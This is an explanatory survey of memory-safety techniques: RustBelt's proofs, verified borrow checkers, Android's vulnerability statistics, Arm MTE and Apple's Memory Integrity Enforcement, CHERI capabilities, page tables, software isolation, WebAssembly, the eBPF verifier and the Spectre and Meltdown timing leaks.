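RustBelt returns to Milner's idea of giving types a meaning independent of the typing rules. It interprets each type as a logical statement of what owning a value of that type requires. Owning a list of numbers, for example, requires the exclusive right to use a block of memory that contains valid numbers. A function's type means that if a caller supplies arguments that satisfy the statements for their types, the function will run without undefined behaviour and return a result that satisfies the statement for its type. Code that the ordinary typing rules would reject can still meet this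 requirement.

The proof has three parts. The first shows that every typing rule is correct under these meanings, so safe code always satisfies its type. The second shows that a complete program that satisfies its type never has undefined behaviour. These two parts are done once. The third shows that a library with unsafe code satisfies the types in its interface, and it has to be repeated for each such library. If all the unsafe code in a program is in libraries proved to do this, the program is safe.

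A shared reference normally allows only reading, but a mutex lets threads write through one. To account for this, RustBelt gives each type a second definition, of what it means to share a value of that type. For a mutex, sharing means roughly that the right to use the contents belongs to the lock whenever no thread holds the lock. A thread receives that right when it takes the lock and must return it on release. Since there is only one such right, two threads can never write to the contents at once.

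Proving libraries safe against a common standard matters because two libraries can each seem safe alone and still be unsafe together. In 2015, Rust had a thread library that let a new thread borrow its parent's data. The parent received a guard object whose clean-up code waited for the thread to finish. But safe code could put the guard into one of the reference-counting cycles described above, so that the clean-up code never ran and the parent could free the data while the thread was still using it. Rust's developers withdrew that interface. RustBelt's definition of what a type means does not guarantee that clean-up code will run, so a library that relied on this could not have been proved safe.

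Jung and colleagues checked their proof in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and verified versions of about ten standard libraries, including the mutex. They also found a previously unknown soundness bug in Rust. But the proof concerns λRust, a smaller language they designed. It leaves out traits, Rust's system for giving different types a common interface, and uses a simpler model of how processors order memory accesses. They translated the libraries into λRust by hand, so a translation error could hide a flaw in the original.

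### Private data can leak from memory-safe programs

The type Amount kept out negative numbers by hiding its contents from other code. Rust's compiler enforces this privacy in safe code, but Tiffany and colleagues point out that unsafe code is allowed to bypass it as long as the code causes no undefined behaviour. A library could therefore pass RustBelt's test for memory safety and still access another library's private fields.

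They demonstrated this on Sesame, a system some of them had built to enforce privacy policies in web applications. Sesame keeps each piece of sensitive data in a private field and checks the policy before releasing it. The researchers wrote a library that converts any object to text, using unsafe code to read private fields. An application written entirely in safe Rust then called this library and logged students' homework answers, against the policy. Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and looks for undefined behaviour, found none. Sesame scrambles the addresses of private data as a defence, but this doubled the running time in small benchmarks and doesn't stop code that swaps a strict policy for a lax one.

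Six other systems had similar gaps. Banning all unsafe code would close them, but few real programs could do without it. A guarantee built on private fields therefore also depends on the unsafe code in every library the program uses, much as Google's web types depend on developers not misusing casts.

### A verified borrow checker

The borrow checker is the part of a compiler that applies the borrowing rules. Move, a language for programs that hold money on the Sui and Aptos blockchains, has one too, and an error in the checker could let an attacker take funds. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new checker for Move and a proof in Lean that its rules are sound.

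Move is easier to analyse than Rust because it does not allow references inside data structures. Every reference is a path that starts at a local variable and goes through named fields, such as s.f. For each pair of references ρ and ρ′, the checker keeps a pattern, paths(ρ, ρ′), that covers every route from the first to the second. The patterns are regular expressions, which can also describe repetition and so summarise what a loop might do. Before the program writes through ρ, the checker requires that

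for every ρ′, paths(ρ, ρ′) matches nothing except possibly the empty path.

Suppose a Move program has one reference to s and another to s.f. The path between them is "f", which is not empty, so the checker doesn't let the program overwrite s. The new value might be of a kind that has no field f. Two references to s itself are acceptable, because the new value has the same type as the old one and both references remain valid. Rust would forbid two references to s if either could write, but Move can allow them because its programs run on a single thread and can't have data races.

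The soundness theorem establishes that a function that passes the checker never follows a dangling reference or uses a value it has given away, however long it runs. The proof is by preservation. It uses an invariant with 35 clauses and has 41 cases, one for each typing rule. The development takes about 39,000 lines, including tests. One researcher produced it in 27 working days with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant from Anthropic. Nowacki and colleagues say such work would traditionally take a person-year, while the estimate in the Lean talk is five to six months. Both figures are estimates because nobody did the same proof without AI for comparison.

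The assistant was good at routine cases and at repairing proofs after a definition changed, and it suggested most of the invariant's clauses. On new problems it often chose a bad strategy, and it once tried to prove a false statement about references created independently of each other. Lean would have rejected any invalid proof, but it could not have detected a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which was a real risk because the assistant had also written most of the definitions. The researcher therefore compared the Lean checker with Move's production compiler on 156 test programs, and compared the formal account of how programs run with their actual behaviour on 31.

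These comparisons are a form of testing, so the structural guarantee covers the rules in Lean but not the production code. The proof attempt exposed a mistake in the new design that would have made it reject some valid programs. The production version accepted all 292,141 packages published on Sui, but Sui had not yet deployed it when the paper was written.

*Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) presents a checker with a soundness proof of about 17,000 lines in Rocq. The checker agreed with an experimental version of the official one on 499 of 510 test programs. Seven of the other 11 passed the verified checker but failed the experimental one, mostly because Rust has stricter rules for lifetimes in function signatures. The compiler that programmers use has no such proof, and Sim (2026) found in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* that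 some of its bugs compromise memory safety.

### Evidence from Android

Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory-safety errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In November 2025, when the year's data were nearly complete, Vander Stoep reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. His figure covers both Google's own code and third-party open-source code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust.

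The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not fall simply because other vulnerabilities became more common.

Rust is not the only cause of this decline. Google found that vulnerabilities disappear from code at a roughly exponential rate as people find and fix them. If they last 2.5 years on average, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/2.5), so new code has about 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. Most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024, but that code was getting older. The count would also have dropped if Google had stopped adding features. Rust and the other safe languages let Android keep growing without introducing new errors of this kind. Google also says that hardening the remaining C and C++ may have helped.

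Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million, so he claims a reduction of more than a thousandfold. A rate based on one vulnerability is uncertain. If such discoveries are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is 4.74 vulnerabilities, or 0.95 per million lines, and the C and C++ rate would still be about 1,050 times as high.

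The age of the code is a bigger worry, since people have had less time to find errors in the Rust. Under the same exponential rule, they would have found only 18% of the errors in code that was six months old. The true density would then be about 5.5 times the measured one, which is still far too small a correction to close the gap. This correction assumes that people search Rust code as hard as they search C++. Davidoff (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, reported dozens of issues of varying severity in popular Rust libraries after he began searching with the AI model GPT-5.5. Those libraries are not Android's own code, but a count of one may partly reflect how little people have searched.

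Google also chose which components to write in Rust. If it picked self-contained ones and left the code most entangled with hardware in C++, Rust would look better than it is. But some of its choices could make Rust look worse. Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, now uses Rust to read images and fonts from the web, where attackers send malformed data. When Vander Stoep compares how quickly developers work in the two languages, he matches changes by size and notes that many of the same people write both. Medium and large Rust changes were about four times less likely to be withdrawn than C++ ones. The vulnerability comparison has no such controls, so "a thousandfold" suggests a very large difference but doesn't measure what Rust alone achieved.

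The low count also suggests that unsafe Rust has fewer vulnerabilities per line than C and C++. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical density of C and C++, those lines would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that the difference arises because reviewers examine unsafe blocks more closely and because small, enclosed blocks are easier to reason about.

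The one vulnerability Google found, CVE-2025-48530, was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. It let the program write past the end of a buffer, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have made it unexploitable anyway. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the processor does not let the program access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, and its guard pages don't surround small blocks, though some newer processors can catch errors in those by tagging memory.

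## Memory safety enforced by the processor

Rewriting old C and C++ code in a safe language is slow and expensive, so much of it will stay in use for years. A processor can protect this code by checking its memory accesses while it runs. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives each pointer and the memory it points to matching numbers, but an attacker can sometimes guess them. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces pointers with capabilities that a program can't forge. With both designs, memory bugs remain in the program, and the processor detects one only when the faulty access happens. It then normally stops the program, so an attacker may still be able to cause a crash.

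### How memory tagging works

A pointer on a 64-bit Arm processor has some bits that the address doesn't need. MTE uses four of them for a tag, a number from 0 to 15. The processor also stores a four-bit tag for every 16-byte block of memory, which adds about 3% to the memory a device needs.

*MTE as a microscope* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) describes how the two tags come to match. When a program asks for memory, the allocator (the software that hands out memory) picks a random tag, writes it to every block in the allocation and puts the same tag in the pointer. On each read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag and reports an error if they differ. When the program frees the memory, the allocator gives it a different tag.

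In the C program that freed an account and then read a customer's note as if it were the balance, suppose the account's memory had tag 6, so the pointer p also has tag 6. Freeing the account changes the memory's tag to 7, and reusing that memory for the note changes it to 11. When the program tries to read the balance through p, the processor compares 6 with 11 and blocks the access.

### The odds of a match

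There are only 16 tags, so the note could have received tag 6 again by chance. The old pointer would then work, and the customer's text would determine the payment. If the allocator picks tags at random, the chance of this is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. For n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (15/16)ⁿ.

This is 47.6% after 10 attempts and 50.8% after 11. By the standards of cryptographic keys, this is very weak protection.

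But an attacker doesn't always get 11 attempts. In MTE's synchronous mode, the processor blocks the faulty instruction, and the operating system can stop the program immediately. The attacker can try again only if the program restarts, as many servers do automatically. If the faulty program is the operating system's kernel, a wrong guess crashes the whole machine, which the owner may notice.

MTE also has an asynchronous mode, which is faster because the processor only records the mismatch and reports it later. The program keeps running in the meantime, so an attack may finish before anything stops it.

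Avraham and Ke calculate that an attack with three steps, each needing a matching tag, succeeds about 0.024% of the time, since (1/16)³ is 1 in 4,096. An attacker would need about 2,800 attempts for an even chance of success. Both figures assume that the three guesses are independent. An attacker who finds one pointer with the right tag may be able to reuse it, and an attacker who can read the tags doesn't need to guess.

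### Errors that tags always catch, and errors they always miss

An allocator can improve on these odds for the most common kind of overflow, in which a program runs off the end of one allocation and into the next. If the allocator always gives neighbouring allocations different tags, the first write into the neighbour is certain to cause a mismatch. This guarantee is structural, as long as the allocator follows its rule and the attacker hasn't changed the pointer's tag.

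One way to follow the rule is to alternate between odd and even tags. But each allocation then has only eight possible tags, so an attacker who knows whether a tag is odd or even can guess it one time in eight. The rule also doesn't help when an out-of-bounds index skips past the neighbour, because the memory it reaches may have the same tag.

Tags can't detect an overflow within a single allocation. In the bank's C program, an overlong name spilled into the balance stored next to it. The whole 12-byte record fits in one 16-byte block with one tag, so a write that spills from the name into the balance always passes the check.

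Tagging can also find unknown bugs. Avraham and Ke traced a crash on an iPhone 17 Pro to two threads in the kernel's networking code. One thread had looked up an object and was waiting for a lock when the other thread freed the object. The first thread's pointer still carried tag 6, but the memory's tag was now 7. On an older iPhone the same mistake had no visible effect, because the allocator filled freed memory with zeros and the code happened to treat a zero as harmless.

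### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple introduced memory tagging with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, as part of a system called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the company studied Arm's original version of MTE and found its weaknesses unacceptable in a defense meant to stop attacks as they happen. Apple and Arm then developed an enhanced version, which Arm published in 2022.

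The allocators in MIE keep different groups of data types in separate pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone. An attacker who exploits freed memory usually wants the program to treat one kind of data as another, like the customer's note that the bank read as a balance. If text and accounts are in separate groups, the note can't occupy the freed account's memory, whatever its tag. One account can still occupy another's freed memory, so MIE uses tags to protect small allocations within each group. Limiting the tags to these cases also reduces the work of checking them.

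All the checks are synchronous. Apple rejected asynchronous checks because they leave a delay that attackers can exploit, but Google's Pixel phones use them for the kernel, according to Avraham and Ke. Arm's original design also let a tagged pointer access untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, without any check, but the enhanced version blocks that.

MIE also has to keep the tags secret. Apple regularly resets the random generator that picks them, so that attackers can't predict the next tag, and a separate monitor protects the kernel's tag storage. Modern processors run some instructions early, based on a guess about what the program will do next, and the timing of this work can reveal secrets. Apple cites research showing that attackers could learn tags on Pixel phones this way. It built its own chips so that a tag's value never affects this early execution.

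*Operating system integrity*, a chapter of Apple's security guide, lists MIE as available on A19 and M5 processors or later, so MIE now covers recent Macs as well as iPhones. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system programs, and developers can turn it on for their own apps.

Apple's own attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild real attacks on earlier iPhones so that they would get past MIE, substituting new bugs where the old ones no longer worked. It could not rebuild any of them. This is good evidence that MIE makes attacks harder, though it comes from tests by the company that sells the product. Apple acknowledges that some bugs survive, including overflows within a single allocation, but considers them extremely rare. Its stated aim is to make spyware much more expensive to develop, which is a weaker goal than making memory corruption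 impossible.

### A kernel exploit on an M5 Mac

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced an attack on the macOS kernel that works on an M5 Mac with MIE switched on. It gives an ordinary user account root access, meaning control over the whole system. The firm believes it is the first public attack of this kind on a Mac with MIE. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac, so the attack alone can't be used to break in from the internet.

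A member of the team found the bugs on 25 April, and the attack was working by 1 May. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, helped find the bugs and develop the attack. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE needed human expertise. Six days is short compared with the five years Apple spent building the defence, but it doesn't show how hard such attacks are in general, because Calif came across this one by accident and doesn't say how many other attempts failed.

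Calif reported the attack to Apple and withheld the technical details until Apple could fix it, so its announcement doesn't explain how the attack avoids the tags. Calif describes the attack as "data-only", which means that it changes the data a program works with and doesn't try to make the program run different code.

Tags can fail to stop this kind of corruption because the processor checks only whether two numbers match, not whether the program should change that data. If a bug lets an attacker write to the wrong field through a pointer with the right tag, the check succeeds. The kernel may later read the altered field through another correct pointer, and that check succeeds too. Longer tags would be harder to guess, but they would not help here because the attacker does not have to guess.

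### Pointers as capabilities

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) gives the processor more information about each pointer. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of an unforgeable ticket to every pointer in a program. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V processor design, sets out the details in a draft standard.

On a 64-bit processor, an ordinary pointer is a 64-bit address. A CHERI capability has a second set of 64 bits, which record its bounds and permissions. The bounds are the lowest and highest addresses that the capability can access, and the permissions specify whether it can, for example, read or write there. Each capability also has a validity bit, which the processor stores separately and which has no address, so no program can write to it directly. (The standard calls this bit a tag, but it has nothing to do with MTE's tags.)

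Every access to memory must go through a capability. The processor checks that the capability's validity bit is 1, that it has the right permission, and that every byte accessed is within its bounds. If any check fails, the processor raises an error.

When the machine starts, the first software to run receives capabilities that typically cover all of memory. Every other capability must come from these, and the processor's instructions can only keep or reduce the bounds and permissions of a valid capability. No sequence of instructions can therefore exceed the limits of the starting capabilities, by the same induction as for Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets.

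### Narrowing one pointer and forging another

Suppose an allocator has a capability for addresses 4096 to 8191. The bank program requests 12 bytes for an account, eight for the customer's name followed by four for the balance. The allocator copies its capability, narrows the copy's bounds to addresses 4096 to 4107, and gives the copy to the program.

The program now needs to copy in the customer's name. It narrows the capability again, to addresses 4096 to 4103, and passes it to the copying function. The customer has typed ten As. The first eight fit, but the ninth would go to address 4104, the first byte of the balance. That address is out of bounds, so the processor raises an error and the balance stays the same. If the copying function tries to extend the capability's bounds to 4107, the processor either raises an error or clears the validity bit of the result, which makes it useless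 as a pointer.

Suppose an attacker finds another bug that lets them write any data into the program's memory, and they write 128 bits identical to a valid capability for the balance. An ordinary write also clears the validity bit for that part of memory, so when the program tries to use the forged capability, the processor finds a validity bit of 0 and raises an error. Changing a single byte of a real capability has the same effect. Under MTE an attacker could succeed by guessing the right tag, but repeated attempts don't help here because even an exact copy of a capability's bits fails.

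However, the processor enforces only the bounds that software has set. CHERI compilers normally give a pointer the bounds of a whole object, such as the account, because some existing C code relies on moving a pointer from one field to another. With that setting, the ten As would still change the balance. A programmer can tell the compiler to narrow a pointer's bounds to a single field, but this may break older code.

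The bounds may also have to be rounded for large objects, though they are exact for small ones. This is because CHERI compresses them to fit the available space, using a format like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. An allocator therefore has to leave some space around large objects so that a rounded capability doesn't reach into the next one.

### What the Morello proof covers

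Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello and shipped the first boards in 2022. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss et al., 2022) proves that its instruction set obeys the rule that capabilities can only shrink. No code can gain authority beyond what it could already reach when it started running, until control passes to other code with its own capabilities, such as the operating system.

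The Morello proof uses the proof assistant Isabelle and starts from Arm's official definition of what each instruction does. That definition is 62,000 lines long and became 210,000 lines when translated into Isabelle. The proof had to cover every instruction, including the many ordinary Arm instructions that Morello inherited, because a single faulty one could let a program forge a capability.

The theorem is about the definition of the instruction set, so a chip whose circuits don't follow that definition could still break the rule. So could a fault that changes a stored capability without clearing its validity bit. The theorem also doesn't show that an allocator sets the right bounds, because an allocator could give out a capability for all of memory without breaking any of CHERI's rules.

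In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Microsoft security researchers Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) reviewed the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. They estimated that CHERI, combined with other defences, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. They judged each vulnerability from its bug report, since nobody had run Windows on a CHERI processor. Up to a third of memory-safety bugs would remain, along with all bugs of other kinds.

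### Freed memory

Bounds don't prevent a program from using memory after freeing it. In the example with the customer's note, p would still be a valid capability for the old account's addresses. *Cornucopia* (Filardo and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to fix this. When the program frees a block, the allocator puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it. From time to time, the operating system searches memory for capabilities that point to quarantined blocks and clears their validity bits. The allocator can then safely reuse the blocks.

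The search resembles garbage collection, and it works in C because the validity bits show exactly which parts of memory hold pointers. Without them, a 64-bit number that looks like an address could be either a pointer or ordinary data, such as a bank balance. The program can still use p between freeing the account and the next search, but will find only the old account. By the time the memory holds the note, p no longer works.

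On benchmark programs, this slowed a prototype processor by less than 2% on average and by 8.9% in the worst case. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, does more of the work in hardware. Whenever its processor loads a capability from memory, it checks whether the capability points to a freed block and, if so, clears the validity bit.

### The costs of CHERI

Pointers take up twice as much space, so programs that store many of them need more memory and fit less data in the processor's cache. The validity bits add only one bit for every 128, or about 0.8%. The hardware can check bounds while doing other work on the same access, which keeps the delay small.

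The greater obstacle is that CHERI needs new processors, and developers have to recompile their programs to get the full protection. Most C code needs few changes. In *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, Watson, Laurie and Richardson (2021) adapted about six million lines of C and C++ and changed only 0.026% of them, roughly 1,600 lines. Problems typically come from code that stores a pointer as an ordinary number and later converts it back, because this loses the validity bit.

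CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system, can run recompiled and older programs side by side. OSnews' *CheriBSD* reports about 10,000 ready-made packages with CHERI protection, including a full desktop. A much larger collection runs without that protection. The main difficulty for users is finding hardware.

### CHERI chips and the RISC-V standard in 2026

The commercial chips that enforce memory safety and are closest to widespread use are microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and medical equipment. In November 2025 the CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of its specification. Finney (2025), in *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released*, says the specification protects even hand-written assembly code against buffer overflows and use after free. Two processor designs already implement it.

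The British company SCI Semiconductor uses one of those designs in its ICENI chips. In the announcement by CHERIoT Platform (2025), SCI's representative said the first chips were on their way back from the factory and mass production would begin in 2026. By September 2026 the company had made its first devices and taken orders worth more than £2 million, but it was still raising money to increase production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) described the processors in November as still in development. ICENI is at most the first commercial range of chips based on CHERI, because Morello came several years earlier, although Tech.eu calls ICENI the first range.

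OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chips are already in Chromebooks, announced in July that its next design would include CHERI as an option, which customers with certified software can leave off. In April, Cox (2026) reported in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business* that the processor company Codasip was selling its low-end business to concentrate on CHERI and related products. Wind River, which makes an operating system for safety-critical machines, had already adapted it to Morello and is now adapting it to RISC-V, according to *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026).

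A common RISC-V standard would let these companies share compilers and other software, but RISC-V International has not finished it. The organisation's *RISC-V Specs Under Development* lists six stages for a specification. The CHERI draft is in the third, stabilisation, when the organisation expects only limited changes but doesn't rule any out. *RISC-V Vote Status*, with entries up to 10 August 2026, shows no vote to freeze or ratify the draft. It does show that the steering committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to give the CHERI group another year. In September, ServeTheHome still listed CHERI as in development.

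## Isolation between programs and the hardware faults that undermine it

Memory tags and CHERI capabilities are recent additions to processors. Most computers use an older mechanism, the page table, to keep programs out of each other's memory. Software can also isolate untrusted code within a single program by checking or rewriting the code before it runs. Both approaches rely on a description of what the processor's instructions do. Real hardware also leaks information through timing and sometimes corrupts its own memory, and attackers can exploit both the leaks and the corruption.

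### Privilege levels and page tables

A processor has at least two privilege levels. The kernel runs in supervisor mode and ordinary programs run in user mode. Some instructions work only in supervisor mode, including the one that selects the page table. If a user program tries to run one, the processor raises a fault, which stops the program and hands control to the kernel.

A program uses virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones on every access, using a page table that the kernel built for that program. The University of San Francisco's *Sv39 Paging* (2026), a guide to a small teaching kernel, explains how this works on 64-bit RISC-V processors. Memory is divided into 4,096-byte pages. A page's entry in the table holds a physical page number and permission bits. Three of these bits allow reading, writing and executing, and a fourth, U, allows access from user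 mode.

Suppose a program reads its stack at virtual address 0x10FF0. (The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, whose digits run from 0 to F.) The last three digits, FF0, are the position within the page, and translation doesn't change them. The rest, 0x10, is page number 16. The processor splits the page number into three indexes, here 0, 0 and 16, and follows them through three tables:

1. A register holds the location of the root table, physical page 0x87FAF. Entry 0 of the root table points to a table in page 0x87FAE.
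2. Entry 0 of that table points to another in page 0x87FAD.
3. Entry 16 of the last table contains physical page number 0x87FAB, with the read, write and U bits set.

The processor adds the position within the page and reads physical address 0x87FABFF0.

If the program tries to execute data on its stack as code, translation reaches the same entry, but the execute bit is 0, so the processor raises a fault. Reading address 0x5000 also raises a fault, because entry 5 of the last table is empty. The highest page in the program's address space holds kernel code for switching between programs. Its entry is valid and executable, but its U bit is 0, so the program can't run that code. In RISC-V's official definition, *Supervisor-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, all these checks come before the step that produces a physical address.

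A program can't reach another program's memory if no entry in its table leads there. It can't add an entry, because the kernel keeps the tables out of its reach, and it can't switch to a different table in user mode. So no sequence of user instructions can break the isolation as long as the kernel fills in the tables correctly and the hardware follows them.

Some kernel bugs are hard to notice. If the kernel sets the U bit on one of its own pages, nothing crashes, but user programs can access that page. The kernel also has to check the addresses that programs pass to it. Otherwise a program could pass a kernel address and get the kernel, which has permission to read it, to copy the data stored there. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the TLB, which isn't updated automatically when the tables change. If the kernel takes a page away from a program without clearing the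 old translation, the program may still be able to use the page.

### Devices and the IOMMU

Network cards, disks and graphics processors can read and write memory directly, without using the processor's page tables. A malicious device, or a properly working one whose driver gives it the wrong address, could therefore overwrite the kernel.

An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) limits which memory a device can access by translating the addresses the device uses, through tables that the kernel sets up for each device. The IOMMU maps memory in whole pages. If the kernel maps only a network card's buffer for incoming packets, the card can access the buffer and any other data on the same pages, but no other memory.

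According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the machine-checked proof of seL4, a small kernel, assumes among other things that devices with direct memory access are either absent or do not misbehave. In practice, someone has to verify the drivers for any such devices too.

### Access lists and capability-based kernels

Programs also share files and network connections, which page tables don't cover. Linux and Windows mostly protect files with access lists, which correspond to the columns of Anderson's table. Each file has a list of users and what they may do. When a program gives the kernel a file's name, the kernel checks the list for the user running the program. Any program can therefore name any file, and it usually has all the permissions of the person running it.

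In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its own use. The billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users choose a file for some of its output, and one user chose the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the kernel let it overwrite the bills. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

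In a capability-based kernel such as seL4, each program has a table of capabilities that only the kernel can change. The program requests an operation by giving a slot number, such as "write to the object in slot 3", and the kernel returns an error if the slot is empty. The program has no other way to refer to an object. For example, a compiler's user would have to pass it a capability for the output file, so a user with no capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write its output there.

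This guarantee depends on which capabilities each program receives at the start. A program that starts with a capability for everything is not confined. Capabilities also make it harder to find out who can access a file, because that information is spread across many programs' tables, whereas an access list keeps it with the file. Most existing software expects to open files by name, so it needs changes or an extra layer of software to run on a capability-based kernel.

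### Isolation by masking addresses

Programs with separate page tables can only call each other through the kernel, which is slow. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues published a method called software fault isolation, which confines an untrusted module inside a larger program. It adds instructions that force all of the module's writes into a fixed region of memory.

Suppose the region runs from 0x50000 to 0x5FFFF, so every address in it starts with the digit 5. The module tries to overwrite a bank balance at 0x81234. The added instructions clear the first digit and then set it to 5:

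0x81234 AND 0x0FFFF = 0x01234

0x01234 OR 0x50000 = 0x51234

The write goes to 0x51234, inside the module's own region, and the balance stays the same. An address that was already in the region doesn't change. The processor doesn't report an error, so a faulty module keeps running and damages only its own data.

A malicious module might try to skip the masking instructions by jumping straight to the write. To guard against this, the method reserves a register for masked addresses, and only the masking code may change it. The register then always holds an address in the region, wherever the module jumps. A checker can scan a module's machine code to confirm that it follows these rules, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

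### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a code format that web browsers and some cloud services use to run untrusted programs. A program's memory is an array of bytes, and every read or write uses a position in that array. If the position is past the end, the program stops with an error.

The engine that runs the module can often do this without an explicit comparison. In the usual 32-bit version, an instruction adds a fixed offset to a position. Both are below 2³², so their sum is below 2³³, or 8 gigabytes. The engine reserves that much virtual address space, plus a small margin, and leaves the unused part without page-table entries, so an access past the end of the array causes a page fault.

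WebAssembly also restricts where a program can jump. A branch can only go to the start or end of a block that contains it. A call either names a function or picks one from a table by number, and the engine checks that a function picked from the table has the expected type. Return addresses are outside the module's array, so a buffer overflow can't change them. Before a module runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks the rules, and researchers have proved the type system sound by progress and preservation.

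A module can affect the outside world only through functions and data that the host program gives it, much like a program with a table of capabilities. Ordinary memory errors can still occur inside the array. If the bank's C program is compiled to WebAssembly, a customer who types ten As still changes the balance next to the name. The trusted computing base also includes the engine, which contains a complicated compiler.

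### How the eBPF verifier checks kernel code

Linux can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the running kernel, for example to filter network packets. They run in supervisor mode, so page tables don't confine them. Linux instead checks each program with a verifier before running it.

The verifier simulates every path the program might take. For each register, it records whether the value is a pointer or a number, and for a number, the smallest and largest possible values. Suppose a program reads one byte, x, from a packet and uses it as a position in a 16-byte buffer. The verifier rejects the access because x could be anything from 0 to 255. If the program first tests whether x < 16, the verifier narrows the range to 0 to 15 on the branch where the test succeeds, and accepts the access there.

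This method rejects some safe programs. If i is between 0 and 15 and j is 15 − i, then i + j is always 15. But the verifier tracks each range separately, so it calculates that i + j is between 0 and 30 and rejects it as a position in the buffer. It also has to show that every path ends, and it rejects the program if it hasn't done so after simulating a million instructions. The kernel depends completely on the verifier's arithmetic, and attackers have taken control of Linux machines by exploiting mistakes in it.

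### Meltdown and Spectre

As with Apple's memory tags, the risk comes from instructions that a processor runs early. If they should not have run, the processor discards their results. The processor's manual guarantees only that registers and memory will end up with the right values. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, which keeps recently used data where it is faster to read. A program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses.

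In January 2018, researchers announced two families of attack that use this effect. Meltdown relied on the fact that kernels commonly placed their own memory in every program's page table, with the U bit off, to avoid changing tables whenever a program called the kernel. On the affected processors, a forbidden read caused a fault, but before handling it, the processor could pass the secret value to later instructions, which left a trace in the cache that depended on that value.

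*Meltdown* (2018) reports that its attack let any user program read all of the kernel's memory, which on Linux and OS X included the machine's entire physical memory. The processor still behaved as its manual specified, because the forbidden read caused a fault and the program never received the secret in a register.

Spectre exploits the way processors predict the outcome of a branch. Suppose a program tests whether x < 16 before reading position x of a buffer. If the test has usually succeeded, the processor may predict that it will succeed again and read the buffer early, even when x is 1,000. It later discards the result, but the cache may already reveal something about the data at position 1,000.

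Meltdown works only on processors that pass on data from a forbidden read. In a Spectre attack, the victim's own code reads memory it is allowed to read, so the U bit doesn't help. Spectre affects any bounds check that uses a branch, including those in Rust and eBPF. Address masking is more resistant because it calculates a safe address without a branch that the processor could guess wrongly. Linux therefore now adds masks to some eBPF programs, and its verifier simulates some of the paths that a processor might take by mistake.

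### Defences against timing leaks

Linux responded to Meltdown with kernel page-table isolation. While a user program runs, its page table contains almost none of the kernel's memory, so a forbidden read can reach almost no kernel data. Developers had designed this earlier to stop programs from finding out where the kernel was in memory, as *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains. It slows calls to the kernel because the processor has to switch page tables each time. It doesn't stop Spectre, and secrets can also leak from other parts of the processor. In *Fallout*, Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues (2019) recovered the kernel's recent writes from the store buffer, which holds writes before they reach the cache.

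Programmers can also write constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which branches the program takes or which addresses it accesses. For example, a program might need to choose a if a secret bit is 1 and b if it is 0. Instead of using a branch, it turns the bit into a mask m, which is all ones or all zeros, and computes

(a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m).

The program performs the same operations in both cases. Cryptographic libraries use this method widely, but a compiler may turn the expression back into a branch, and some processors take longer to run certain instructions depending on the data. Constant-time code also protects only the secrets it handles, not data that other parts of the program leak.

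A kernel can reduce leaks between programs by clearing the caches and branch predictors whenever it switches from one program to another. This slows the next program down and doesn't help when two programs run at the same time on one core, as hyperthreading allows. The developers of seL4 tried this and found that some x86 and Arm processors keep state that no instruction can clear. The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential does not cover leaks through timing.

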